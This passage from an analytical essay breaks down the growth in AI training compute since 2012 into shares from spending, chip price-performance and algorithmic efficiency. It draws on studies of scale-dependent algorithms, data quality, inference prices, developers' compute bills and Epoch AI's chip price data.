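If algorithmic efficiency had improved 10× a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Both models are Transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences between them could explain such a gain. Even the 22,000-fold gain estimated in the 2024 study is hard to trace to particular inventions.

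*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes experiments in which a team at MIT took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding each word's position cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. Moving a step that keeps the signals in the network at a stable size cut it by a factor of 1.87, and a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, cut it by a factor of 1.67. Changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%.

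The savings also overlap. The separate gains since the pre-Transformer era multiply to 21.7×, but the team measured a difference of only 7.9× between a complete modern network and a complete old one. Even with savings from techniques that the team didn't test, including better data, the total would be less than 100×, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

The team then looked for improvements whose benefit grows with scale. They trained modern Transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of language network before the Transformer, at a range of sizes. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because text is never fully predictable. The team estimated this part at 1.9 and measured how the rest fell:

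> Transformer: loss − 1.9 is proportional to compute^−0.093
>
> LSTM: loss − 1.9 is proportional to compute^−0.067

Ten times the compute removes 19% of the avoidable loss in a Transformer but only 14% in an LSTM, so the gap in efficiency widens as models improve. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. An older Transformer without the later improvements had almost the same exponent as the modern one (−0.089), so those improvements seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

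A second gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule under which a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla after the model they trained with it. The two rules give similar results for small models, but the results differ more as training runs grow.

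The table extends the measured trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the paper takes as a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360× | 100% |

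The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most of the 2.6× in the third row comes from mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each token. The paper takes this gain from other studies. The total is equivalent to 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. It is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and the difference might come from better data, errors in the exponents or many small improvements. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same changes may give only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives over ten years.

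### How spending can look like algorithmic progress

Suppose a developer uses the same Transformer design for three years and triples its spending every year, while the price of computing stays the same. In the first year, an LSTM would need 100 times as much compute to match the developer's model. Based on the two measured exponents, the compute an LSTM needs grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or 1.39, so it increases 4.6 times whenever the Transformer's compute triples.

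| Year | Spending on the run | Cost of matching it with an LSTM | Measured efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $1 billion | 100× |
| 2 | $30 million | $4.6 billion | 153× |
| 3 | $90 million | $21 billion | 235× |
| 4 | $270 million | $97 billion | 359× |

Algorithmic efficiency measured against the LSTM rises 1.53× a year, although nobody has invented anything since the first year. The share formula attributes 28% of the growth in effective compute to algorithms and 72% to spending. But effective compute wouldn't have grown at all if the developer had kept spending $10 million a year. If efficiency is measured against the Transformer instead, it stays constant and the formula attributes 100% of the growth to spending.

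The same thing can happen with real data, because compute budgets have risen steadily over time. An equation that assumes the same saving at every scale will therefore attribute the widening gap to the passage of time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as mistaking the growing advantage of one old invention for a series of new ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that, with compute growing 4.1× a year, the efficiency of a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer rises 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't rise relative to an ordinary Transformer, over which its advantage stays at 2×.

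This makes the result important for the division into three factors, but the evidence for it is thin. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says the experiments show "conclusively" that past progress favoured large scales. That seems too strong, because the largest networks in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters and took around 10¹⁷ operations to train, by the usual rule for estimating training compute. The 2023 figures extrapolate the trends to roughly 100,000 times that much compute.

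Small errors in the exponents become large when extrapolated this far. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still agree with the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of the paper gave a much larger total, which Ho quotes as more than 20,000× at 10²³ operations. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout the range that the MIT team tested, so that finding is better supported than the 3,360× estimate.

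The LSTM exponent may also understate how well LSTMs can scale, because researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has put similar effort into large LSTMs. Earlier studies disagree on whether a network's design affects the exponent. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech, but other studies found little change in the exponent across designs or optimisers.

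The study is also limited by the period it covers. It includes the Transformer, from 2017, and the Chinchilla rule, from 2022, but nothing after 2023, such as training for reasoning. It therefore can't explain the gains that later studies found in newer models, although it can explain why the 2024 estimate was so high. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which would not be expected if the improvement came from scale-dependent methods.

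### How much of the gain is better data

Better data is the other main explanation. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of the progress compute doesn't explain comes from better training data, so calling it "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web text. They now process it heavily, add text written by other models, and choose material for the tasks they want a model to do well. Millidge sees 2022 to 2024 mainly as a period of larger models and more data, but thinks true algorithmic advances have since begun to matter more, including those that made reinforcement learning work.

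Developers' spending on data fits this account. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Developers have therefore bought part of the gain in "algorithmic" efficiency with money that isn't counted in the compute cost of a training run.

Training on text from a stronger model can also save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. But distillation can't fully explain the very fast progress that some studies found, because some of them tried to exclude distilled models.

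The 2024 study's preferred fit credits more efficient use of data with 17% of the improvement from the 2012 network to GPT-3, and more efficient use of parameters with only 2%. This is weak support for Millidge. Ho has since said that small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse the result, and the equation can't distinguish better data from a better way of learning from the same data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) reports a direct experiment. Patel and Han took a publicly documented model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the same switch in model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic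 scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a design effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But improving both together saved less compute than multiplying the separate savings would suggest. The combined gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, compared with 44× from multiplying 12× by 3.7×. The MIT team found a similar overlap between improvements in design.

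The yearly rate of 1.57× is about half the standard 3×. It leaves out post-training, synthetic data and methods that developers keep secret. It also comes from runs about two million times smaller than GPT-4's, and scale could change the balance between data and design improvements in two ways. Strict filtering probably helps small models most, because they can absorb only a little text, while a large model needs so much that strict filtering would force it to train on the same text many times. Many design changes also make very large runs stable or fast enough to be practical, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. The result is good evidence that data mattered a lot in small models, but data's two-thirds share may not hold at the frontier.

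Other comparisons of datasets give smaller gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although that study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. The MIT team didn't test data. Some theories of scaling predict that better data also steepens the scaling curve. If so, data quality and scale dependence may partly be the same explanation.

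### Falling prices as a check

The cost of using a model gives some evidence that doesn't depend on estimates of training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculated this cost by multiplying the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. Its price records run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include 93 models for GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The paper estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell among the models that offered the best value.

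Prices fell 5× to 10× a year. To separate better technology from shrinking profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them. After they also removed the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about 3× a year, which they attribute to algorithms in the usual broad sense, including distillation.

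That figure matches the standard one for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement means little, because the first figure measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. Distillation may explain most of the fall in that compute.

Prices fell 31× a year among models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, but only 1.7× among those with the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3× to 18× a year, because the models were larger and produced more text as they reasoned. About half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending on each run of the benchmark.

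Cottier and colleagues found in 2025 that the price per token for a given level of performance might be falling 10× to 1,000× a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figure. They priced whole benchmarks instead of single tokens, which accounts for the extra tokens that newer models use, especially when they reason. Their data start in April 2024, so they exclude any unusually fast price cuts when the market was new. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

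None of these price declines measures training efficiency, so they don't belong in the table of estimates above. The overall declines cover everything that makes a model cheaper to use, including better chips, lower margins and smaller models. Some of these savings require more training compute. A small model is cheap to run, so developers often train one on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This takes more compute than the most efficient way of reaching the same performance, but it makes each answer cheaper. Patel and Han say frontier models are overtrained by up to 100 times by the Chinchilla standard.

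## 2023 to 2026: Spending and chip prices during the data-centre boom

The training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard. The compute figure covers the five largest models at any time and has a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The dashboard gives no sample, start date or price basis for the cost figure. That figure is much higher than the 2.4× a year that Cottier and colleagues found in 2024, which could mean that spending is growing faster than before or that the two figures measure different things.

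### From 2.4× to 3.5× a year

The 2.4× rate covers frontier models of every kind since 2016, including image-recognition and game-playing systems, and uses amortised cost in 2023 dollars. Epoch AI's list of these costs now runs to xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about $500 million. Counting only language models released since 2020 gives faster growth:

| Starting model | Cost | Rise in cost to Grok 4 | Cost growth in a year | Compute growth in a year |
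|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena, January 2020 | $200,000 | 2,500-fold | 4.2× | 4.7× |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | $2 million | 250-fold | 2.9× | 4.2× |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $40 million | 12.5-fold | 3.0× | 3.9× |

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting model. Starting from Meena, an early chatbot, raises the rate because Google trained it on its own cheap chips, which kept its cost low. A trend line through all seven language models that set a new cost record from 2020 onwards rises 3.3× a year. So 3.5× is probably a rate for language models since 2020, and the change of sample explains most of the difference from 2.4×. Growth in the record cost did not clearly accelerate. It was 2.9× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.0× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

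Adjusting for inflation matters much less. If the 3.5× figure is in current dollars, removing inflation of 3% or 4% a year would lower it only to about 3.4×.

### The missing data since early 2025

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports only limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. It still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the highest training cost in Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Growth of 3.5× a year would have produced a 65-fold rise by then, and even 2.4× a year an 18-fold one. Either the cost of the largest runs has grown more slowly than both trends, or the most expensive recent runs are missing from the data. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the leading companies no longer publish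 the details needed to estimate costs.

When a developer keeps those details secret, analysts have to rely on partial information about hardware, on benchmark scores or on leaks. Epoch AI therefore grades its estimates by confidence. It expects a "confident" estimate to be right within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30.

Errors of this size distort a growth rate much more when it is measured over a short period. If compute grows 5× a year and the estimate for the last model is wrong by a factor of 3, the measured rate would be between 4.0× and 6.2× a year over five years, but between 2.4× and 10.4× over 18 months. The 5× trend is therefore good evidence of how fast compute grew from 2020 to early 2025, but weak evidence of its growth since then.

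The size of data centres gives a rough idea of how large a training run could be. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. A run that used all of it for 100 days, at 25% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would perform 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations, six times as many as Grok 4's training took. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would have required 4.8 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. A developer could have reached that with a longer run, better utilisation, less precise arithmetic or several sites at once, but only by committing an enormous amount of hardware to one model.

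Capabilities have meanwhile risen faster than before. On Epoch AI's combined capability scale, the best score has climbed 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Outsiders have too little data on recent training compute to tell how much of that rise came from larger training runs.

### What the companies spend

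Much more is known about total compute spending. Anthropic's has grown about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The recent figure is based on a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) puts that revenue at $17 billion, which makes the compute bill about $9.9 billion. The growth was uneven. Press reports put the bill at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with a doubling expected in the second.

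OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI is also the only frontier developer that has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these disclosures into H100-equivalents, using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and assumptions about which ones OpenAI used:

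| End of year | Power | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Capacity per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 0.5 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 0.6 million |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 0.9 million |

Power tripled each year while computing capacity roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. Capacity rose about 17-fold over the two years. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

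OpenAI's cloud bill is consistent with these numbers. If its capacity grew at a steady rate during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents. The $16 billion bill for the year then works out to about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, a normal rental price.

No other frontier developer has published comparable figures. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.6 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier group and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's group are the least certain, because both share their parent company's chips with advertising systems and other internal uses, and Google's chips also serve cloud customers. DeepMind could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million.

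### Why total compute can outgrow the largest run

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about as fast as the training compute of frontier models had grown until early 2025. But a company can quadruple its capacity without training a larger model, so OpenAI's largest training run may not have grown as fast.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips could in principle have performed all the operations of Grok 4's training in less than two weeks at 25% utilisation, using under 4% of a year's capacity. The share of capacity a company chooses to give its largest run therefore limits that run's size, and several other uses compete for the same chips.

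**Serving users.** OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between research and serving users in 2025, after using the larger part for research in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion, or 40% of its compute bill, on serving its models, according to Epoch AI's analysis of press reports. In the same analysis, serving took 21% of the compute bill at MiniMax and 5% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers with much less revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Since the company charges mainly by use, serving customers must have taken much of its new compute.

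**Experiments.** Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. If half of the $16 billion in 2025 went to research, the research budget grew 1.6-fold, to about $8 billion. If final runs had still taken a tenth, spending on them would also have grown 1.6-fold. With chips improving 1.5× a year, their combined compute would have grown about 2.4-fold, while OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled. Compute for any single model would have grown even less if OpenAI had divided the budget among more releases. All of these figures are rough.

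**Reinforcement learning** is a form of post-training in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer strengthens the behaviour that leads to correct results. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. A developer can apply more reinforcement learning to a model it has already trained on text and release it as a new model, without paying for a larger first stage. The published estimate includes this extra compute only if someone outside the company knows about it.

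Fast growth in a company's total compute doesn't show that its largest training run has grown as fast. That run could also grow faster than the total for a while if the company gave it a larger share of its chips.

### Six times as many new chips, then 2.5 times

The worldwide supply of chips limits all of these uses together. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had caused a surge in demand for Nvidia's H100. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Some of the data suggest a further slowdown within that period, but it isn't statistically significant.

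It may also be a pause between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Other suppliers can fill part of such a gap. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

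The total stock of AI chips has grown at a higher rate, about 3.3× a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI, and people easily confuse the two rates. Both can be right, because the stock can keep growing faster than sales for some time after sales growth slows. Suppose chip makers sell 1 unit of capacity in 2022, 6 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 37.5 in 2025. Sales grow 2.5× a year after 2023, but the stock rises from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5 units. It therefore grows 3.1× in 2024 and 2.7× in 2025, gradually approaching 2.5×.

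### How Epoch AI measures price-performance

Growth in the capacity sold comes partly from higher spending on chips and partly from better chips. To separate the two, Epoch AI combined sales and prices for 24 kinds of chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it calculated:

> performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The resulting average weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. A very cheap and fast chip hardly affects the average if few people buy it. This makes the measure more useful for explaining compute growth than a trend based on chip launches, because a chip adds no computing capacity until someone buys it.

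Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1.58 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At the chip's 2025 price of $26,000, this is 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. The published table is scaled so that this value equals 1.

The last quarter of 2024 shows how the average works. It was the first quarter with sales of the GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation:

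| Chip | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar | Spending × performance per dollar | Part of spending | Part of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 19.62 | 0.90 | 17.7 | 51% | 36% |
| GB200 | 7.70 | 1.72 | 13.2 | 20% | 27% |
| H20 | 4.02 | 0.32 | 1.3 | 10% | 3% |
| Trainium2 (Amazon) | 0.78 | 4.26 | 3.3 | 2% | 7% |
| TPU v6e (Google) | 0.73 | 5.72 | 4.2 | 2% | 8% |
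| Other | 5.68 | 1.75 | 9.9 | 15% | 20% |
| All chips | 38.53 | **1.29** | 49.6 | 100% | 100% |

Dividing 49.6 by 38.53 gives $1.29 per trillion bit-operations per second, or about 7.8 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. The same calculation for the previous quarter gives $1.03. The rise came partly from the GB200 and partly from higher sales of Amazon's and Google's chips.

### Growth of 49% a year, most of it in one jump

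A trend line through the 12 quarters shows performance per dollar rising 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. Without the correction for inflation, growth is 45% a year.

The line averages over very uneven growth in performance per dollar. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, it rose only about 6% a year, because buyers were mostly getting the same H100 at a slightly lower price. It then roughly doubled within a year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips. In the last quarter of 2025 it rose by less than 3%, because most spending was already on Blackwell. Without Rubin sales, another flat stretch in the first half of 2026 would not be surprising, although rising TPU shipments would make one less likely.

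Adding up the quarters of each year shows how differently money and chips contributed:

| Year | Spending on chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in performance sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

Higher spending accounted for the vast majority of the growth in 2024, but better chips contributed more than higher spending in 2025. This change shows that a single year is a poor guide to the hardware trend. The figures cover sales to the whole industry, so we can infer little from them about how any one developer paid for its largest training run.

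Three years may also be too short to establish a long-term rate. The series begins when buyers had largely moved from the A100 to the H100, and ends just after they moved to Blackwell. The H100 gave only about 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, so a series that began a generation earlier would have risen more slowly. The GB300, the most common Blackwell chip by the end of 2025, gives about 3.6 times the performance per dollar of the A100, which went on sale five years before it. That is 1.3× a year, the same rate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found for whole machines between 2019 and 2025. For a forecast that spans several generations of chips, 1.3× to 1.5× a year seems a safer assumption than 1.49× alone.

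### Margins, in-house chips and the H20

Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in this data. Much of the difference arises because Nvidia's prices include its profit margin, while Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. That is the right price for Google when it trains its own models, but Anthropic and other companies that rent TPUs pay more because Google adds a margin. Google and Broadcom have recently begun to sell TPUs directly, which should eventually provide a market price.

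In-house chips therefore raise the level of the average. They could also raise its growth rate, if buyers moved towards them, even if no chip became better. That does not seem to have happened up to the end of 2025. Between the first and last quarters of the series, performance per dollar grew 1.40× a year for all chips and 1.46× for the Nvidia chips that the table lists separately. (Both rates are lower than the 1.49× from the trend line, which takes account of every quarter.)

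The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, had a small effect in the other direction. It gave only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about 10% of spending in the second half of 2024 and had disappeared from the data by the end of 2025. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, average performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold with the H20 included and 2.2-fold without it. American developers had no reason to buy the H20, so the performance per dollar of the chips they bought improved slightly less than the published average.

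The prices are approximate. Epoch AI uses one representative price per chip, except for the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Large customers may pay less, and the figures omit later discounts on other chips. They also exclude the rest of the server and the network, which roughly doubled the cost of the A100 cluster in the GPT-4 calculation. If those parts improve more slowly than the chips, the cost of a complete cluster falls more slowly than the cost of the chips.

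### Peak speed and number formats

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits per operation corrects for much of the gain from using shorter numbers. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones gets the same score in both formats. Counting operations alone would show a doubling in speed when a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on the same chip.

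With this correction, the 49% excludes the extra training per dollar that a developer gets by learning to train in 8-bit numbers without harming the model. The opposite error, overstating the gain, is possible when a chip is unusually fast in one very short number format, because only developers whose methods work in that format benefit from the speed.

Peak speed is also only an upper limit. Chips often wait for data from memory or other chips, so real performance depends on the software, model design, memory and network. High-bandwidth memory, which doesn't raise peak speed, made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A measure based on peak operations includes the cost of that memory but not the waiting time it saves.

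### When rental prices rise

Purchase prices matter most to companies that own their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and rental prices moved in the other direction in 2026, with the price of a GPU-hour rising by about 30% by May. A developer renting the same chip therefore gets 23% fewer operations per dollar. The run of 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example, which cost $22 million at $2 per chip-hour, costs $29 million at $2.60.

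The purchase price of a chip reflects what its maker charges, while the rental price also reflects current demand from other customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could process was growing 3× to 4×. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on capital expenditure that year and still not have enough compute to meet demand. Some of that money paid for leases and power contracts, which add capacity only later.

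Anthropic's agreement to rent SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre shows how much a company may pay for immediate access to chips. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, and a year's rent would be about twice what the chips cost to buy. The true price is lower because the sum also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

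Developers with long fixed-price contracts may have avoided the increase. Those that did not got less computing per dollar, so some of the growth in their 2026 bills reflected higher prices caused by scarcity rather than additional compute. The usual cost estimates omit this effect because they start from the hardware's purchase price.

### Raw compute and useful output

Chips' performance at running models has grown much faster than their raw compute. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. Li combined chip sales with an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Each unit of raw compute could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

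A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read a large part of the model's parameters from memory. An agent working through a long task must also keep a long record of earlier steps available. A chip with faster memory and better connections can therefore serve many more users, even if its peak speed is no higher.

Direct measurements support this. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Blackwell systems served far more per megawatt than systems from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. On a similar test, Nvidia reports up to ten times lower cost per million tokens for the GB300 than for the H200, whereas Epoch AI's price data give only a 2.3-fold advantage in peak performance per dollar. Nvidia's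 figure is a seller's best case, so the gain on most workloads probably falls between the two.

The result also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the AI chips in its analysis, running one large open model, could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on how much text the model had to take into account.

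None of this raises a model's training compute, which counts operations regardless of how efficiently the chip performs them. But reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, so faster inference makes that part of training cheaper. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the training budget, the 49% figure may increasingly understate how much training a dollar buys.

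## How the three shares changed after 2020

Standard estimates show that hardware has improved more slowly than spending or algorithmic efficiency has grown in every period since 2012. Spending clearly grew fastest until 2018. Since 2020, the standard estimates are 3.5× a year for spending and 3× for algorithmic efficiency, but the uncertainty about algorithms is much larger than the gap between the two rates.

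### The shares in three periods

The table below applies the share formula to three periods. For 2012 to 2018, it uses OpenAI's finding that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, along with doubling times of 2.5 years for computing per dollar and 16 months for algorithmic efficiency, the AlexNet rate. Spending accounts for the rest of the growth in compute after price-performance is subtracted. For 2016 to 2024, the growth in cost comes from Cottier and colleagues and the growth in compute from Sevilla and Roldán. For the years since 2020, both come from Epoch AI's dashboard. In these two later periods, price-performance accounts for the growth in compute that remains after spending is subtracted, and algorithms improve 3× a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found for language models. The last column instead uses the 10× a year that Anson Ho gave as his best guess for Epoch AI in 2026.

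| Step | 2012–2018 | 2016–2024 | Since 2020 | Since 2020, algorithms at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, growth in a year | 11.5× | 4.2× | 5× | 5× |
| Spending | 11.5 ÷ 1.32 = 8.7× | 2.4× | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Price-performance | 1.32× | 4.2 ÷ 2.4 = 1.75× | 5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.68× | 3× | 3× | 10× |
| Effective compute | 19× | 12.6× | 15× | 50× |
| Doublings in a year: spending | 3.13 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
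| Doublings in a year: hardware | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Doublings in a year: algorithms | 0.75 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 3.32 |
| Doublings in a year: total | 4.28 | 3.66 | 3.91 | 5.64 |
| **Share of spending** | **73%** | **35%** | **46%** | **32%** |
| **Share of hardware** | **9%** | **22%** | **13%** | **9%** |
| **Share of algorithms** | **18%** | **43%** | **41%** | **59%** |

Each share is a factor's doublings divided by the total, so spending's share since 2020 is 1.81 ÷ 3.91, or 46%.

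The 73% for 2012 to 2018 is higher than the 67% from the cumulative totals. The calculation behind the 67% assumed faster hardware progress and compared six years of algorithmic gains with little more than five years of compute growth.

### How much of the change is real

In the table, spending's share falls from 73% to less than half, while algorithms' share rises from 18% to more than 40%. Much of that rise comes from using different measures for the two periods, because the 16-month rate describes image classifiers and the 3× rate describes language models. Ho and colleagues fitted a single rate to all of 2012 to 2023, so the 3× rate can also be applied to the early period. With that rate, algorithms account for 31% of the growth from 2012 to 2018, and spending for 61%.

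OpenAI's compute trend also ends with AlphaGo Zero, which makes it unusually steep. With Epoch AI's rate of 6.9× a year up to mid-2020, the early shares become 55% for spending, 9% for hardware and 36% for algorithms. On these more comparable figures, spending's share fell only from 55% to 46%, as growth in spending slowed from about 5.2× to 3.5× a year. The share for algorithms rose even though the calculation assumes they improved at a constant 3× a year.

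The table also seems to show spending's share recovering after 2020, from 35% to 46%, while hardware's fell from 22% to 13%. This is probably an artefact of the data, because the two periods overlap for about four years and so don't separate the years before 2020 from the years after. If spending had grown 2.4× a year over the eight years from 2016, and 3.5× a year in the last four of them, it would have grown only 1.6× a year in the first four. The same arithmetic gives 3.5× a year for training compute in those first four years, so computing per dollar would have needed to grow 2.1× a year. That is hard to believe, because even during the switch to 16-bit numbers, the speed per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre chips grew only about 1.8× a year.

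The choice of models can explain the difference. Without the models trained on Google's chips, cost grew 3.0× a year instead of 2.4×, a significant difference (p < 0.01), and price-performance grew 1.4× a year. The shares for 2016 to 2024 then become 43% for spending, 13% for hardware and 43% for algorithms, almost the same as the split since 2020. The three shares probably changed little around 2020, and the larger shift came a few years earlier, when the very fast growth of the first deep-learning budgets ended.

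### Hardware in last place

Comparing spending with hardware doesn't require an estimate for algorithms. Spending accounted for 89% of the growth in training compute from 2012 to 2018, 61% from 2016 to 2024 and 78% since 2020. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

Hardware also ranks below algorithms as long as algorithmic efficiency grows faster than 1.43× a year. Nearly all the estimates are well above that, but the lowest are close. Epoch AI directly measured growth in hardware price-performance at 1.49× a year, with an interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. That interval includes the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured for algorithms and data together in small models.

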